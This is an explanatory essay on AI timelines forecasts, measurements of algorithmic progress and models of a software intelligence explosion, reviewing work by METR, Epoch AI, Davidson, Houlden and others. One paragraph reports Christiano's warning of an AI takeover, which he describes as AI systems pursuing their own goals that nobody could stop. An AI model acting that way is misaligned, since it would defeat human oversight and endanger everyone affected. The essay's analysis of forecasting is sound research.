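In November, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was multiplying the pace by 1.7. That would put this measure, previously the one furthest behind the *AI 2027* scenario, five months ahead of it.

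They focus on two milestones. A Superhuman AI Researcher is, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather work with it alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than top experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work, so it would arrive near the end of the period Davidson measures. They all now think the Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, and they give a 35–65% chance that the Top-Expert-Dominating AI will arrive before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo had the earliest forecast in the group, a 50% chance that the Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029. Eli Lifland's median was about 2030.

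They used several methods, which produced these dates for the Superhuman AI Researcher:

| Method | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in "research taste", the skill of choosing what to try | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff say AI gives them | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research help per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
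| Keep only those runs of the group's own model that match the new estimate of 1.7 | February 2027 |

A toy model by Davidson gives superintelligence in about a year, but only on the assumption that better software alone can produce runaway progress.

The agreement between these dates is less impressive than it looks, because several of the methods start from the same recent evidence and an error in it would move their dates together. The February date is the weakest, because its method keeps only runs that were very unlikely under the group's model. Even on Kokotajlo's settings, the model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up this large by November 2026. A miss of that size may mean that the model is wrong about other things too. Lifland and colleagues looked for the fault but report no strong conclusions. When they also require the model to match a smaller speed-up of 1.2 in May,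 its forecast moves later.

Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed the most important data from METR's report before publication, so outsiders can't check the estimate that most influenced this forecast. It also describes the shortest forecasts as outliers, even among people who worry about extreme risks. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thinks some people ignored what the companies were already saying and are now overcorrecting.

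The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, disputes the trend lines more directly. Between June and October 2026, the length of the real research tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* or the usual benchmark charts would suggest. He attributes the gap to the benchmarks, which favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong. His figures come from OpenAI and Google, so they don't contradict METR's estimate about Anthropic. But METR based that estimate on scores on well-specified tests, the kind Naam distrusts.

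In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo and the economist and AI researcher Ege Erdil estimated the chance that before 2029 an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo put it above 50% and Erdil at about 20%, although Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. They agreed that even 20% was high enough to require a serious plan.

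Christiano had argued for years that takeoff would be smooth, so his change of tone drew particular attention. Christiano (2026) said in his Hinton Lectures on AI safety in Toronto (*One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*) that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years and a meaningful risk within six to twelve months. By takeover he means AI systems pursuing their own goals that nobody could stop, so he was forecasting a consequence of rapid progress as well as its speed. He added that no quantitative model supports such numbers and that any figure is a subjective opinion.

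He gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) a more direct forecast in *Paul Christiano*, putting the chance of superintelligence within a year at maybe one in three if developers don't slow down. According to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), he had also raised his odds of sustained acceleration from 50% to about two-thirds in two months, while warning that the data deserved little confidence. One of his reasons was that AI systems now did acceptable work on about 40% of a benchmark's freelance jobs, which take a person about ten hours, up from fewer than 2% a year earlier.

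BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he also thinks AI brought more mathematical advances in October 2026 than the whole previous decade had seen, and that machine learning might be next because it resembles mathematics. He conceded that machine learning is messier and depends more on scarce computing power. These differences are serious because a proof can be checked without a training run.

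Christiano's one-in-three case fits badly with the slow takeoff he expected in 2018. At 3% growth, world output would have risen by only about 13% in the four years to November 2027. If superintelligence arrived by then and output doubled within the following year, the takeoff would be fast by his own definition, because output would not have doubled over a four-year period first. The takeoff could still be slow if factories, power stations and regulators held output back for several years after superintelligence arrived.

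## How much of AI progress comes from better software?

The length of a takeoff, by Davidson's measure, depends on how fast effective compute grows, and part of that growth comes from software. Researchers measure the software part as algorithmic progress, the fall in the compute needed to reach a given level of AI performance. They estimate that this compute falls by a factor of about 3 to about 60 each year. The estimates differ partly because the studies measure different things. The studies also share two problems. Some gains appear only in very large training runs, and some of what the studies count as better algorithms is better training data.

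### Effective compute, worked through

Suppose a laboratory trains a model with 10^25 arithmetic operations. A year later it has four times as many chips, so it can use 4 × 10^25 operations to train the next one. Its researchers have also found methods that reach any given level of performance with a third of the compute. The new model will be as good as one trained by the old methods with 12 × 10^25 operations, so effective compute has grown by a factor of 4 × 3 = 12.

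Because the two factors multiply, we use logarithms to divide the increase between them. Log 4 is 56% of log 12, so the chips account for 56% of the increase and the software for 44%. At this pace, the thousandfold rise in effective compute that Davidson and colleagues associate with a GPT-sized step would take 2.8 years. If the laboratory could buy no more chips but its software kept improving at the same rate, the step would take 6.3 years.

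These numbers are close to some published estimates. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the compute used in notable training runs has grown about 4.5 times a year and training efficiency about 3 times, for a combined gain of more than 10 times a year. Work done after the main training run, such as teaching a model to use tools, may contribute another factor of 3, bringing the total above 30. But that last factor is an informal estimate from Anthropic, which gave no reasoning for it.

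### Fitting a curve to old models

The simplest way to measure algorithmic progress is to choose a level of performance, find the models that reached it, and plot the compute each one used against its release date. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) compared image classifiers this way. The compute needed to match AlexNet, the best classifier of 2012, had fallen by a factor of 44 by 2019, or a factor of about 1.7 per year.

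Few language models perform at exactly the same level, so Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, fitted a single formula to about 231 of them. The models date from 2012 to 2023, and the researchers compared how well each one predicts the next word in standard collections of text. They started from a known scaling law:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the prediction error, N is the number of adjustable parameters in the model, D is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants. A bigger model or more text reduces the error. To account for better methods, Ho and colleagues multiplied N and D by factors that grow exponentially with the year of publication. If a later model has a lower error than its size and training text would predict, the difference is attributed to its publication date. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D,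 so the growth rates of the two factors add up to the growth rate of effective compute.

Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given result halved about every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. At that rate, efficiency improves a little under threefold a year, or about 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023. The physical compute used in training grew about a millionfold over the same period, so they concluded that compute had contributed more than algorithms. A second calculation attributed 60–95% of the improvement to compute. The 22,000-fold figure is an extrapolation, since no comparison between models in their data shows a gain of even 10,000-fold.

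The formula also assumes that every laboratory has equally good software on a given date. Parker Whitfill, now at METR, argued that this assumption could make the estimated rate as much as nine times too fast. Anson Ho, the study's joint first author, admits in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that the objection is potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal".

### Putting benchmarks on one scale

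How well a model predicts text is only a rough guide to what it can do, and most benchmarks are useful for only a year or two before the best models get nearly everything right. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 38 benchmarks to compare models over a longer period. It gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty on the same scale. A model's expected score on a benchmark is 50% when the two are equal, and rises along an S-shaped curve as its capability increases. Old and new models can be compared because many models have been tested on several of the same benchmarks. GPT-4's estimated capability is 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65, and the best models improved by about 0.55 a year.

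To separate software from compute, the researchers used the equation C = k log F + b, where C is capability, F is training compute, b is the quality of the software and k measures how much capability rises with compute. They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, because models within a family differ in size but share the same training recipe. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by an estimated 0.297 a year, slightly more than half of the total annual gain in capability. A developer with no new methods would have needed about 6 times as much compute each year (e^(0.297/0.168)) to match the gain from software.

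The answer depends heavily on k, which comes from only twelve models. If extra compute raises capability only a little, it takes much more compute to match a given improvement in software. The Llama 2 family alone implies progress of about 4 times a year, and the Llama 3.1 family alone implies about 20 times. Ho and colleagues don't know why the two differ so much. Their full range is 1 to 50 times a year, and their central estimate rises to 9 if they follow the models with the best software instead of the most capable ones.

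### Catching up with an existing model

Matching an existing model is usually easier than building the best one yet. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher measured how quickly the compute needed to match a given model falls. The paper is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. Scher used an index that averages scores on ten benchmarks and set thresholds at 5 points, 10 points and so on. For each threshold, he found the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, then fitted a line through them.

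The resulting rates range from about 2 times a year at 50 points to about 30,000 times at 45. Their median is 16, and an average weighted toward the thresholds Scher trusted more is 57, which he rounds to 60. Without the 45-point threshold, that average falls to about 25. The line for that threshold begins with Grok 3, for which xAI used an enormous amount of compute. About a week later, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the same threshold with far less, and Scher acknowledges that nobody made that much algorithmic progress in a week.

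A direct comparison gives some support to a high rate of software progress. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, released about seven and a half months after the company's Qwen2.5-72B, outperformed it with roughly a tenth of the training compute. At that pace, the training compute needed for a given level of performance would fall about 40-fold in a year.

Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher and co-author of the benchmark study, first objected that Grok 3 and one Llama model were driving the result. In the discussion below *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, he withdrew this objection after Scher excluded both models and again got a median of 16× per year, with a weighted average of 44×. Shah still considers the estimates too high, because developers increasingly tune models to benchmarks and because test questions leak into training data. But he agrees that 3× per year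 is too low for catch-up progress. Scher's own best guess is 20× per year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

Distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a larger one, is one reason catching up is easier. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of a larger model, BERT, and took 3% of the compute to train. But someone had to train BERT first, and copying a better model can't extend what the best models can do. Catch-up rates are useful for predicting how soon a dangerous ability will spread to developers with less money, but a software intelligence explosion depends on progress at the frontier, where there is no better model to copy.

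### From 3 to 60

The last column of the table shows how much these differences change the time until a developer could match today's result with a thousandth of the compute.

| Estimate | What it measures | Fall in compute per year | Time to a thousandth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Predicting text, before any later training | About 3 times | 6.3 years |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Combined benchmarks, most capable models | About 6 times | 3.9 years |
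| Epoch AI | Anson Ho's judgement, all training included | About 10 times | 3 years |
| MIRI | Cheapest model to match a benchmark score | 16 to 60 times | 2.5 to 1.7 years |

The lowest estimate covers only the main training run and ends in 2023, before developers began training models to reason at length before answering. On some science and mathematics tests, early reasoning models gained as much as earlier models would have from about 10 times the training compute. The benchmark studies include at least part of this gain but not the extra compute a reasoning model uses every time it answers, so some of the compute they count as saved has only moved from training to answering.

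Scher counts distilled models, while the benchmark study tries to exclude them, which raises his figure relative to the study's. Both studies also use so few models that one unusual release can change the estimated rate at a given threshold several-fold. Ho's judgement of 10 times a year has an 80% interval of 2 to 50, and he says it might change from day to day. These estimates support the claim that software has been improving several-fold each year, but they give little support to a forecast that depends on whether the rate is 3 or 10 times a year.

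### Gains that grow with the size of the training run

Curve-fitting can show that efficiency improved, but not which inventions were responsible. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues looked for the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain. They built a small modern language model, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model then needed. Most changes made less than a twofold difference.

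Together, all the tested improvements cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 predicted by multiplying their separate savings. Including published estimates for better data and other improvements that couldn't be tested brought the total to about 76, leaving a factor of roughly 290 unexplained.

The researchers found most of the missing gain by varying the size of the training run. Before 2017, the standard design for language models was the LSTM, which reads text one word at a time. The transformer, which replaced it, can process all the words of a passage together during training. To reach a modest level of accuracy, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer. At a higher level it needed 29 times as much, and the researchers' curves imply about 77 times at 2017 compute levels.

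Extending the curves to 2023 gives a gain of 352 times for the switch from the LSTM to early transformers. A better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text, usually called Chinchilla scaling after a DeepMind model, adds a further gain of 3.7 times. Everything else contributes about 2.6 times. Together, these gains multiply to roughly 3,360 times, or 2.1 times a year, and the first two changes account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. For someone training a very small model with 10^16 operations, the same decade of research would have given a gain of only about 20 times.

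If a new method's advantage grows with compute, algorithms can appear to improve steadily even after researchers stop inventing new ones. For example, the method's advantage over the old one might double with every tenfold increase in compute. If compute rises tenfold a year, the method's efficiency relative to the old one will have doubled after one year, quadrupled after two and risen eightfold after three. A researcher would report that algorithms are improving 2 times a year, although nobody has had a new idea since the method was invented. If compute stopped growing, the measured progress would stop too.

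Gundlach and colleagues show that the choice of comparison affects real estimates. They consider a series of ever larger transformers that use mixture of experts, a design that runs only part of the model for each word. The efficiency of these models grows 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but not at all when measured against ordinary transformers, because they are always twice as efficient. A quoted rate therefore means little unless we know which older method the researchers used for comparison.

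These results depend on a very long extrapolation. The largest transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, and the researchers extended its curve by several powers of ten to reach the training runs of 2023, so a small error in the slope produces a large error in the result. An earlier version of the paper put the total at 6,930 times, about double the revised figure. But other evidence also suggests that scale matters. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a University of Chicago team reports that it reviewed past advances, ran some small tests, and found that the largest algorithmic advances had needed a great deal of compute to develop and validate.

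Scale can't explain all of the progress either. Epoch AI points out that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, and Ho thinks better data is the more likely reason.

### Better algorithms or better data?

All these methods attribute to software any improvement that compute doesn't explain. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025) argues that most of this improvement comes from data. Developers once trained models on barely sorted web pages, but they now filter their text heavily, mix sources with care and generate new examples for the tasks they want a model to do well. They also spend heavily on data. Surge AI, which sells training data, took in more than $1 billion in revenue. Millidge accepts that algorithms have recently begun to contribute more, for instance through reinforcement learning, which rewards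 a model for successful answers.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) tested the claim by training small models on different combinations of published training recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. For models trained with 10^19 operations, switching from 2019 to 2025 data cut the compute needed for the same performance by a factor of 12, while switching from the 2019 to the 2025 recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7.

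When Patel and Han changed the recipe and the data together, the improvement averaged 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over the six years. Multiplying the separate savings would give 44 times. The savings in compute clearly overlap, as they did in the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, so multiplying a list of separate improvements will probably overestimate the total. Patel and Han describe the two kinds of gain as mostly independent, which may be true of benchmark scores, where adding their effects explains 88% of the variation.

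The experiment's small scale also favours data. A small model has little capacity, so it benefits greatly from removing the worst text. A large model can learn from far more text, and strict filtering may leave it with too little. Patel and Han add that much research on model design aimed to keep very large training runs stable, and a small experiment can't show the value of that work. Their comparison also doesn't measure the transformer's advantage, because their oldest recipe, GPT-2, was already a transformer.

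Researchers probably disagree partly because they measure different things. Gundlach and colleagues came within a factor of 6.5 of the 22,000-fold gain without counting any improvement in data, which suggests that better data contributed modestly to how well models predicted standard texts before 2023. Data could matter much more on benchmarks, because developers can choose or write training material that resembles the tests. The 2024 study by Ho and colleagues can't settle how much better data contributed, because its formula doesn't separate the gains from better text from the gains from using the same text better.

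The answer affects what would happen if AI systems took over the research. Most of the datasets that Patel and Han tested are selections from the same archive of web pages, and nobody can keep improving a selection from a fixed archive forever. But Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, notes that automated researchers could make this sort of progress by simple trial and error, training on different data and checking the results. Progress from better data could therefore speed up at first and then slow down as the material runs out, unless AI-written text turns out to be a good substitute.

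### Steady progress without feedback

Even the highest of these estimates describes ordinary exponential growth if the rate stays constant. Human researchers could cut the compute needed for a given result by two-thirds every year for decades without any ideas from machines. Someone can therefore accept that software is improving very quickly and still reject Good's argument, Kurzweil's rising growth rates and a fast takeoff.

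Software progress may be getting harder even if its rate is steady. Suppose 1,000 researchers triple the efficiency of training in a year, and each tripling takes twice as much work as the last. If the number of researchers doubles every year, efficiency keeps tripling every year. If the number stays at 1,000, the second tripling takes two years and the third takes four.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard economic model of innovation in which, with a fixed research staff, progress speeds up only if a 1% rise in efficiency raises the output of new improvements by more than 1%. In industries from farming to semiconductors, the effect has been well below 1%, which agrees with Thorstad's point that ideas get harder to find. Studies of past AI software also put the effect below 1% when people do all the research. One of the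 paper's measures, the time needed to train a model to GPT-2's level, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026 through better algorithms. That averages to a factor of about 2.5 a year, which is fast, but the average doesn't show whether the pace was rising.

A rise in the rate of progress would not prove that AI caused it. Ho and colleagues (2025) found that the best models' capabilities began to improve almost twice as fast in the spring of 2024. They think reasoning models, which people invented, probably explain why progress that year beat the earlier trend. Their method also falsely detects a change 38% of the time on simulated data in which the rate stays the same.

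Whether AI's help could outpace the growing difficulty of research depends on the returns to software research, and estimates of these returns are uncertain because past progress is uncertain. According to Epoch AI, several estimates assume that software improved only threefold a year. If the true figure is nearer tenfold, the returns were higher than estimated. But if much of the improvement came from training the same designs on more chips, the estimates include gains that didn't come from software research, and the returns were lower.

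## Could better software alone cause an intelligence explosion?

Better software could cause an intelligence explosion on its own if AI systems took over AI research and each improvement made the next one quicker to find. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which AI systems expand the research workforce as they get better and faster at the work, and this workforce then produces still better AI systems. A company could do this with the chips it already owns. Whether progress would speed up depends mainly on r, the returns to software research, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. The main estimates are close enough to 1 that neither outcome would be surprising.

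### Three feedback loops

Software is one of three things that AI could improve in order to produce better AI. Davidson and colleagues also consider chip technology, where AI designs better chips, and chip production, where AI and robots mine the materials, build the factories and run them. They give very rough estimates for each loop:

| What AI improves | Work it has to take over | Chance that this loop alone would accelerate | Possible gain in effective compute |
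|---|---|---|---|
| Software | All research at AI companies | About 50% | A trillionfold |
| Chip technology | All research at chip designers, chip makers and their equipment suppliers | About 65% | A millionfold |
| Chip production | All labour in building and running chip factories | About 80% | 100,000-fold, using energy captured on Earth |

They expect the software loop to start first, partly because it has the shortest delays. AI companies can also observe their own researchers and generate the data they need to automate them, and the work takes place entirely on computers. Chip research is harder to automate because its experiments are physical and much of the knowledge belongs to specialists at other companies, who pass it on through apprenticeship. Automating chip production would also require advanced robots, and robotics has been one of the slower areas of AI.

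The loops that start later are more likely to accelerate. Historically, each doubling of hardware research effort has led to about five doublings of computing power per dollar. In chip production, twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, so growth would be faster than exponential if the robots also improved their own design and raw materials didn't run short. Davidson and colleagues put the chance of acceleration at about 75% for software and chip technology together, and about 90% for all three loops. These figures leave out regulation and conflict. If the software loop were too weak to cause an intelligence explosion, one could still happen later and more slowly. In one scenario that Davidson and colleagues find fairly plausible, software improves about a thousandfold and then slows down, and another explosion begins once AI also designs and makes the chips.

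### When does progress speed up?

Suppose AI systems do all the research and the stock of chips stays fixed. When software efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. But researchers find the easy improvements first, so the next doubling takes more work. We can use r to compare the two effects:

1. Software doubles r times for each doubling of cumulative research, so one doubling of software requires cumulative research to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r).
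2. Each doubling of software therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before.
3. The workforce has doubled in the meantime, so the time needed is 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as before.

This ratio is 1 when r is 1, which gives exponential growth. If r is higher, the ratio is below 1, so each doubling takes less time than the one before and growth is hyperbolic.

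Eth and Davidson illustrate the difference in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) by imagining a single AI researcher that writes one paper a month. They assume that the first doubling of efficiency takes two papers, and that each doubling also doubles the number of papers written per month. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last (2, 6, 18), the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, so progress slows down. If each takes only one and a half times as many, the second doubling takes 1.5 months, the third takes just over one, and the formula gives infinite efficiency after eight months.

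The next table starts with a doubling that takes three months. Ten doublings improve software efficiency about a thousandfold.

| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29% shorter | 3 weeks | 4 days | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 1.9 months | 1.1 months | 19 months |
| 1 | The same | 3 months | 3 months | 30 months |
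| 0.7 | 35% longer | 9.8 months | 43 months | 160 months |

If r is 1.2, progress is a software intelligence explosion by definition, but software takes more than a year and a half to improve a thousandfold. The explosion would also be hard to recognise at first, because the gap between it and slower progress becomes enormous only later. After a year, software has improved about 32-fold at r = 1.2, 16-fold at r = 1 and nearly 8-fold at r = 0.7.

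Progress that is slowing can still be fast for a while. Eth and Davidson think software efficiency now doubles about every six months, and that fully automating the research might shorten this to a month or two. If the first doubling took one month and r were 0.7, software would improve about 30-fold in a little under a year. They estimate very roughly that this is similar to today's yearly AI progress from software and extra chips together, and it would happen when AI systems could already do all AI research. A ban on new chips at that point would therefore not stop progress immediately.

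All of these times assume that doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace of progress. In practice, researchers would duplicate work and compete for the same chips to run experiments on. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden, accounts for this by changing the ratio to 2^(p(1/r − 1)), where p measures how much extra researchers help. Their central value of 0.3 means that doubling the workforce raises the pace by only about 23%. Progress still accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if r is below 1, but both changes are more gradual. With a first doubling of three months, ten doublings would take about 26 months at r = 1.2 and 46 months at r = 0.7.

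The threshold for r is easy to confuse with Cunningham and colleagues' threshold for a fixed research staff, which past AI software did not reach. If r is 1.2 and the staff doesn't grow, a 1% rise in efficiency raises the output of new improvements by only about 0.17%, less than the 1% needed for progress to speed up. But if AI systems do the research, the same 1% rise also adds 1% more researchers, so output rises by about 1.17% and progress speeds up. At r = 0.7, output rises by only about 0.57%, which is too little for progress to speed up.

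This extra feedback exists only if better software produces more researchers. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse contrast it with the Xerox 914 photocopier of 1959. The photocopier saved trips to the library for researchers, including the Xerox employees working on the next photocopier, so it created a feedback loop. But the loop had almost no effect because copying was a small part of their work.

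### What do past improvements suggest?

We can estimate r before AI automates research by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Eth and Davidson collect these estimates, most of them from Epoch AI:

| Field | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, measured by the data needed | 1.6 |
| Programs that solve logical constraints | 3.5 |
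| Linear programming, a method of optimisation | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

Eth and Davidson consider the image-recognition figure the most relevant, but its range runs from 0.8 to 2.4. Even that range is too narrow, because Epoch AI used the number of researchers to measure total research effort, and the researchers' average quality may have changed. The figure of 4 for algorithms in general is much less reliable. It comes from dividing the typical algorithm's 28% annual improvement by the growth in US programming jobs and computer science degrees, about 7% a year, and a count of programmers is a poor measure of how much effort went into inventing algorithms.

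These estimates also measure only efficiency. They leave out improvements made after the main training run, which multiply the gains from better training, and the new abilities that better software gives AI. Eth and Davidson think each of these could raise r by up to a factor of two, so they guess that r is now between 1 and 4. They then lower the range to between 0.5 and 2 because the past gains came while researchers had more computing power every year. Each doubling would take twice as long as the last if r is 0.5, and 29% less time if r is 2.

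Another weakness is that most of the image-recognition evidence concerns the computing power needed to train a system, whereas the size of an AI workforce depends on the computing power needed to run it. Eth and Davidson also have only indirect evidence that each doubling of research brings a fixed number of software doublings. Manufacturing costs fall in a similar pattern as factories produce more, but those savings come largely from practice rather than research. Eth and Davidson accept that their whole analysis could fail if this assumption about research is wrong.

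MacAskill and Moorhouse give the feedback loop a roughly even chance of producing acceleration. Their estimate comes from a note by Davidson and colleagues that draws on the same kind of evidence as Eth and Davidson, so it does not independently support Eth and Davidson's conclusion. Davidson and colleagues describe the note as rough and say they are less confident in its methods than usual.

### How fast would it be at the start?

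Davidson and Houlden simulate what happens after AI takes over all AI research. They assume that an AI company replaces each human researcher with 30 AI systems that are as capable as the person but think 30 times as fast. The company then has 900 times as much intellectual labour. They expect software progress to become only 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8, because experiments still need chips and extra researchers get in each other's way.

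A simple economic model gives a factor of 15. Having 30 times as many researchers makes progress only 2.8 times as fast, and having each of them think 30 times as fast multiplies that by 5.5. The five researchers surveyed gave answers that imply a factor of 10 when asked about the whole effect, and 28 when asked to estimate particular benefits separately, such as fewer bugs and more small experiments. People often overestimate a total when they add up its parts, so Davidson and Houlden's lower median seems reasonable. But five people's guesses about work nobody has yet seen are weak evidence for any number.

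Davidson and Houlden then estimate r by starting with image recognition and making a series of adjustments:

| Step | r after this step |
|---|---|
| Efficiency of training in image recognition | 1.4 |
| Count gains in capability as well as efficiency | 2.8 |
| Add improvements made after the main training run | 4 |
| Assume no growth in computing power for experiments | 3 |
| Assume no larger scale of hardware to explore | 1.7 |
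| Allow for easier improvements running out by 2030 | 1.2 |

The final figure is above 1 only because of the step from 1.4 to 2.8. Without it, and with the other adjustments made in proportion, the figure would be about 0.6 and progress would slow down. Davidson and Houlden include the step because more efficient training lets a company produce smarter AI researchers as well as more of them. They estimate from small machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity that doubling training efficiency is as useful as doubling the number of copies twice.

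Quality can matter more than numbers. In 1999, Garry Kasparov won a chess game against tens of thousands of people who voted on moves suggested by four world-class players. An upward adjustment is therefore sensible, but the game doesn't show how large it should be for AI research. Davidson and Houlden also calculate r using only the cost of running AI and get 1 to 2, but that calculation leaves out the last three steps in the table. Including them would bring even the top of the range below 1.

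Their final range for r is 0.4 to 3.6, a factor of three on either side of 1.2. They put the chance that r is above 1 at about 60%. That percentage follows from the range they chose, so it expresses their uncertainty rather than a measured frequency.

### How much could software improve?

A continuing explosion also requires that software can still improve. Davidson and Houlden assume that r falls steadily to zero as software approaches its limits. They think these limits are between 6 and 16 factors of ten above the first AI systems that can automate AI research.

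The first part of this estimate compares how efficiently AI and people learn. A person's brain performs the equivalent of about 10^24 operations while the person grows up and learns. If the first fully automated researcher takes 10^28 operations to train, software would have to improve 10,000-fold before AI learned as efficiently as a person. In a similar comparison, MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that a model needs 10^29 operations to match a human, and get a gap of about 100,000-fold. Both figures depend on guesses about the brain and about how large the first such model will be.

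Davidson and Houlden then ask how much better than a human brain a learning system could be. They multiply seven separate guesses:

- More training data for a brain of the same size: 10 to 100,000 times better.
- A larger share of relevant material: 3 to 10 times.
- Better teaching material: 3 to 300 times.
- Fewer physical constraints on the design: 3 to 100 times.
- The best features of different people's brains in one system: 3 to 10 times.
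- A better basic learning algorithm: 3 to 30 times.
- Better communication between copies: 3 to 10 times.

Together these give a gain of 4 to 14 factors of ten. Davidson and Houlden reduce the upper figure from 14 to 10 because some of the gains may overlap.

The most important guess is about training data. A brain has about 10^14 connections, but a person receives only about 10^9 seconds of experience in thirty years. That is far too little by the rule developers use to balance a language model's size against its training text, though nobody knows whether the rule applies to brains. The largest gain in training efficiency that Davidson and Houlden found in Epoch AI's records was about a hundredfold over three years, and even their lower estimate is far above that. There are good reasons to think software could learn more efficiently than people do, but estimates of how much more are largely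 guesswork.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect training algorithms to become about 1,000 times more efficient over ten years without a software feedback loop, and a billion times more efficient with one. They assume the same growth in chips in both cases, so software accounts for the whole difference.

### What do the 60% and 20% figures mean?

After running many simulations with different values, Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that software would deliver more than three years of AI progress in under one year, and about a 20% chance that it would deliver more than ten. A "year of progress" means the recent yearly gain from software and compute combined. Since they assume that half of this gain comes from software, three years of progress requires six years' worth of software improvements.

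Three years of progress would be a large change, about the same as going from GPT-2 to the first version of ChatGPT, or from there to o3, one of OpenAI's reasoning models. But the 60% figure doesn't depend much on an intelligence explosion. If software progress became six times as fast on the day AI took over and stayed at that speed, there would still be three years of AI progress in one year. Under Davidson and Houlden's range, the initial speed-up already has about a 60% chance of being above six.

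When we put their median values into the formula, the acceleration is modest. Software progress starts at 8 times the recent pace and gets roughly a quarter to a third faster over about five months, until r falls to 1 and progress begins to slow. The first year still brings about four years of progress, mostly because of the initial jump. Reaching ten years of progress in one usually requires either a larger initial speed-up or an r that stays high while software improves by many factors of ten. The 20% figure is therefore a better guide to the chance of a dramatic explosion.

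Davidson and Houlden point out that earlier AI systems would already have made some of the easy improvements, leaving fewer for fully automated researchers to find. Yet when they simulate a gradual increase in AI's contribution over five years, the chance of more than ten years of progress in one year rises to 32%. This simulation starts earlier, with a higher r and more room for improvement before the limits. The result depends heavily on such choices.

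A rough calculation from their model gives about a 20% chance that the explosion would be faster than the median forecast behind *AI 2027*. Bostrom thought a transition lasting days or weeks was plausible, but they consider it less likely than he did. They also think thirty years of progress in a single year would require a radically new approach to AI or extraordinary room for software to improve.

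### Objections to the estimates

According to Davidson and Houlden, Erdil and Barnett (2025) doubt that a software intelligence explosion would last beyond one tenfold improvement in algorithms, or just over three doublings. At r = 1.2, the fourth doubling would take only about 30% less time than the first, even if researchers never got in each other's way. Progress would therefore accelerate briefly rather than begin a rise to superintelligence.

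A deeper problem is that researchers and computing power increased during the same years. If extra computing power had produced all of the gains in image recognition, the estimate of r would still be 1.4, even though adding researchers to a fixed stock of chips would have achieved nothing. We would learn more from periods when research effort and computing power stopped growing together at steady rates. Cunningham and colleagues say the returns to research still need to be measured under such conditions.

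Gundlach and colleagues' experiments make this problem more serious. On a logarithmic scale, the 20-fold gain they found for very small models is only about 37% of the 3,360-fold gain they found as training runs grew. Davidson and Houlden allow for fixed hardware by multiplying r by 9/16, or about 56%. Using 37% instead would lower their median estimate of r from 1.2 to about 0.8. That correction is probably too large, because an AI company would have far larger computers than the experiment assumed, but a plausible change in this one step can turn the predicted acceleration into a slowdown.

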